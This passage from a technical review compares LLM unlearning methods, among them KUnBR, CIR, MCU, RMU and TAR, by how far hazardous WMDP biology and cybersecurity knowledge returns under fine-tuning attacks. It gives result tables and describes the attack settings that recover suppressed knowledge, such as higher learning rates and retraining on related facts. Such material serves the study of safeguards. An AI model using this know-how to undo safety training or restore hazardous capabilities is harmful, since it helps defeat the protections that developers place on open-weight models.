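3. Move one selected block into a copy of the original model, freeze the rest of that copy and unlearn again. Then return the block to the unlearned model and repeat with the next one.

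In the third step, layer 25 is back in its original state, so it no longer hides what layer 10 supplies. But all the other original layers supply hazardous knowledge too, and the inserted block may lower the forget loss by learning to suppress what they add. That would make it another cover layer. Several such layers could be harder for an attacker to undo than one, even if much of the knowledge remained.

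The score has a common weakness of gradient measures, which is that it rises sharply in the last two layers. Guo, Wen and colleagues attribute this rise to those layers' role in producing the output, and therefore exclude any block that contains those layers.

The table shows WMDP accuracy before and after Deeb and Roger's relearning test.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.6% | 59.2% |
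| RMU | 29.9% → 64.9% | 24.8% → 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 30.5% → 62.4% | 26.8% → 52.2% |
| KUnBR | 29.2% → 38.8% | 23.6% → 42.7% |

The recovered share for KUnBR is 26% on Llama-3-8B and 54% on Zephyr-7B. Gradient difference is a useful comparison because it uses the same loss. On Llama-3-8B, the two methods also left the model with similar scores for reasoning and factual recall. Longer training probably doesn't explain KUnBR's results, since it took 17 minutes on one dataset and gradient difference took 20.

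This is good evidence that re-insertion helps, at least after a first round of ordinary unlearning; without that round, accuracy on Llama-3-8B returned to 56.6%. The result is much weaker evidence that the method found the layers that hold hazardous knowledge. Guo, Wen and colleagues got more forgetting from the blocks they selected than from blocks near the input, blocks near the output or an even spread, but they compared these before any attack, when suppressed and removed knowledge look the same.

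They ran the attack after re-inserting different shares of the blocks, using questions about the years of historical events. With 16 blocks, accuracy after the attack was 25% for the top quarter, 50% for the top half and 15% for the top three quarters. With eight blocks, it was 45%, 30% and 32%. These results are erratic, whereas adding lower-scoring blocks should change little if the highest-scoring ones held most of the knowledge. Re-inserting three quarters of the blocks worked at least as well as one quarter in three of the four settings tested.

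Methods that change only one place in the model can also be vulnerable to attack. LUNAR, which retrains a single MLP matrix, did not prove robust in an independent test in 2026.

### Removing shared directions from each update

Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that unlearning fails because it changes representations that harmful and harmless knowledge share. An attacker can restore the forgotten facts by retraining the model on other facts, because this repairs the representations that both rely on.

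For each token, unlearning changes an MLP matrix W in proportion to

g · aᵀ

where a is the vector that enters the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. The change affects another prompt to the extent that the prompt's own input vector overlaps with a. Suppose the input is (3, 1, 0) for "The capital of France is" and (3, 0, 1) for the same sentence about Spain. The overlap of the French vector with itself is 10, and its overlap with the Spanish one is 9. Unlearning that Paris is the capital of France would then weaken the fact about Madrid 90% as much. When Sondej and Yang tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, the figure was 84%.

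Removing the shared first number leaves (0, 1, 0), which doesn't overlap with the Spanish vector. In real models, shared information is spread across many entries, so CIR uses principal component analysis to find the directions, or combinations of entries, along which a set of vectors varies most. Before each update, it removes the average vector and the 24 strongest directions from the inputs, and the average vector and the 36 strongest directions from the gradients.

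An earlier method from Sondej and colleagues, MUDMAN, filtered single weights instead, changing a weight only if moving it in the same direction would lower both the forget loss and the retain loss. Sondej and Yang found that this filter didn't prevent all the damage. An update's side effects tend to follow whole rows and columns of the matrix, and in one example, removing entire rows and columns reduced the side effects from 33% to 5% of the intended effect.

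CIR also comes with a new forget loss, called MLP breaking:

forget loss = max(0, new output · original output) / average squared length

The method pushes each MLP layer's output on hazardous text towards a right angle with the original output. Training can also lower a cosine loss like KUDA's by adding a large unrelated vector, which may disrupt the model, but adding such a vector does not lower the dot product between the two outputs. In the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the loss acts on MLP layers in blocks 6 to 12 of 32.

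Sondej and Yang stop unlearning as soon as the model's loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. They chose this limit after attacking the models from 50 unlearning runs in the same way and comparing the results. Forgetting achieved before the limit survived the attack, but later forgetting could usually be reversed. This could help explain Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, since they allowed far more damage to the model.

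The attack retrained each model for 100 passes over 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. The best baseline was Circuit Breakers, which pushes the whole residual stream, not just the MLP outputs, towards a right angle with its original direction. By Sondej and Yang's measure, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers did in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

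Those ratios reflect the baseline's failure more than CIR's success. If one method leaves accuracy 30 points below the original after an attack and another leaves it 1 point below, the ratio is 30, and it would double if the second method lowered accuracy by only half a point. Circuit Breakers was, however, given a generous damage limit of 3%, because no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one point within CIR's limit.

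### Dominant and minor components

A second team, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), has since tested CIR on the same model with the same kind of attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports the scores themselves and introduces the team's own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). The table shows accuracy before and after the attack. MMLU scores are for the models unlearned on cybersecurity and biology, in that order.

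| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 52.8%, 45.5% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% | 64.1%, 63.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8%, 58.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0%, 64.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware training | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 65.3%, 64.9% |
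| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7%, 64.5% |

CIR held up in this test and barely reduced the model's general ability. The improvement depended on combining CIR's filter with its loss function. The loss function alone didn't prevent recovery of the hazardous knowledge, and the filter helped much less when used with RMU's loss function.

Xiao and colleagues attribute CIR's success to the fact that an attack reverses changes in some directions faster than in others. They ranked the directions in the MLP outputs by how much the outputs vary along them, and a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change in the many minor directions.

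With simplifying assumptions, they derive

recovered share of a change ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of a change in a dominant direction within ten steps. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps reverse only 2.3%, and reaching 90% takes 1,000 steps.

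MCU removes the average vector and the dominant components from a model's representations before it computes the forget loss, so the loss depends mainly on the minor components. CIR filters the weight updates instead, and the two can work together. Without CIR, MCU lowered accuracy after the attack only from 55.8% to 52.0% in cybersecurity and from 58.8% to 57.5% in biology.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions MCU removes. They took the directions from the top of the ranking, from the middle or at random, and kept the loss, the CIR filter and the number of directions the same.

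| Directions removed | Cybersecurity after attack | Biology after attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (CIR only) | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |
| Middle of the ranking | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Dominant | 31.6% | 26.4% |

Removing random directions did not help, so the choice of direction seems to matter. The result is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. The held-out fifth contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so each biology question accounts for 3.4 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices, but a gap of three points is still small.

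MCU's advantage remained among models with almost equal accuracy before the attack, and also appeared on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Still, MCU may not be the best addition to CIR. Sharpness-aware training, which Xiao and colleagues consider unreliable, did better than MCU in cybersecurity and worse in biology.

### How strong were the attacks?

A method that survives ten examples may fail against a larger attack, and the tests differ enormously in size:

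| Test | Attack data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Unrelated text | 10 examples |
| Tian and Zhou | Biology forget set | 5 to 50 examples |
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | Biology forget set | Up to 60 examples |
| Sondej and Yang; Xiao and colleagues | Other facts on the same subject | About 90 to 160 facts, 100 passes |
| Guo, Wen and colleagues | Other facts on the same subject | About 630 questions |
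| O'Brien and colleagues (filtered pretraining data) | Biothreat-related text | 300 million tokens |

The number of examples is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Shankar and colleagues report that Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities with just ten unrelated examples. But when Tian and Zhou fine-tuned an RMU model on 500 Wikitext passages, its biology accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 31.5%. Wikitext is particularly weak attack data because it was part of the retain set. Unlearning had already trained the model to behave normally on it, so fine-tuning had little to correct.

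The attack's learning rate matters too. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several learning rates, and the table shows biology accuracy at two of them. TAR is a defence that trains the model against simulated attacks.

| Method | Before attack | Low rate (10⁻⁶), 510 steps | Higher rate (10⁻⁵) |
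|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 63.4% after 30 steps |
| Sharpness-aware NPO | 27.5% | 45.6% | 62.6% after about 43 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 63.8% after about 66 steps |

TAR appears to resist the attack almost completely at the low learning rate but fails quickly at the higher one. An attacker can try several rates and keep the best result, so a defence should be judged by its worst score. The main comparisons of CIR and MCU don't vary the learning rate in this way, so a better-tuned attack might recover more.

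Training for more steps might also help an attacker, because the formula from Xiao and colleagues implies that minor components recover slowly rather than never. Rosati and colleagues note that optimizers that use the loss's curvature can speed up training further. Xiao and colleagues reply that minor components carry details specific to each fact, so training on other facts gives no consistent signal for restoring them, however long it lasts. Sondej and Yang's tests of CIR in different layers support this argument. Accuracy had levelled off by the end of every attack, so more passes over the same facts would probably not have recovered much more.

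Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which trains the unlearned model to copy the original model's internal activations. After this attack, cybersecurity accuracy reached 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 35.8% with CIR, and only 28.7% with CIR and MCU together. The attack isn't a realistic threat, because anyone who had the original model would use it directly, but it helps check whether the usual attack's training objective limits recovery.

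An attack can raise accuracy without recovering hidden knowledge. Sondej and Yang looked at the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose after an attack. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of them, compared with 14% of the other questions, so the attack may have taught the model to guess better.

General damage to a model can also make attack results misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked many unlearned models with the same budget. Gradient ascent had ruined one version of Zephyr-7B, and the attack raised its accuracy on hazardous questions by 17 points. But its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, so the attack had partly repaired the model. The version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU scored close to chance on hazardous questions before the attack and regained 28 points.

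### Place or direction?

In one test, Sondej and Yang applied three versions of their method to different ranges of layers in a 32-layer Llama model. They did not train on a retain set, and they allowed each version the same amount of damage. The table shows cybersecurity accuracy after the attack.

| Method | Layers 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers loss | 55.2% | 57.2% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
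| Circuit Breakers loss + CIR | 51.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| MLP breaking loss + CIR | 47.4% | 37.4% | 44.5% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

Without CIR to choose the right directions, no range of layers gave lasting forgetting in these tests, and the best and worst ranges differed by only 2.1 points in accuracy. Adding CIR lowered accuracy in every range, by 3.6 to 13.5 points. Switching to the MLP breaking loss lowered it by a further 3.6 to 10.4 points.

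The choice of layers still matters with CIR. With the MLP breaking loss, the result for layers 6 to 12 was 10.8 points lower than for layers 18 to 24. This agrees with the many studies that found early-to-middle MLP layers the best place to remove hazardous knowledge. But layers 24 to 30 came second, only 3.6 points behind layers 6 to 12, which is hard to explain if the knowledge is mostly in the early layers. The figures come from a search for good settings, so small differences could be noise.

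Sondej and Yang changed only MLP layers, partly because they believe models store knowledge there and partly because CIR would be complicated to apply to attention. Their results support acting on MLP outputs instead of the whole residual stream, but don't show what would happen if CIR changed attention weights too.

The benefit of choosing directions is harder to separate from the benefit of causing less damage. In Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, MLP breaking raised the loss on ordinary text by 13% without CIR and by 0.1% with it. If Sondej and Yang are right that avoiding shared directions keeps the damage low, the two benefits are the same. The layer test supports this view, because CIR still improved the results when every version had the same damage limit.

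The attacks on CIR and MCU test a narrower kind of removal than a developer needs. For each WMDP question, Sondej and Yang had a language model write sentences stating the tested fact, and put three of them in the forget set. Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of forget set. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of a whole hazardous field would need to list orders of magnitude more facts. Sondej and Yang point out that existing collections of text on these subjects are mostly harmless, and that publishing a better one would be a security risk.

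CIR also protects whatever many texts have in common. This works well for unlearning separate facts, but it probably leaves intact most of the laboratory and programming skills that hazardous work shares with ordinary science.
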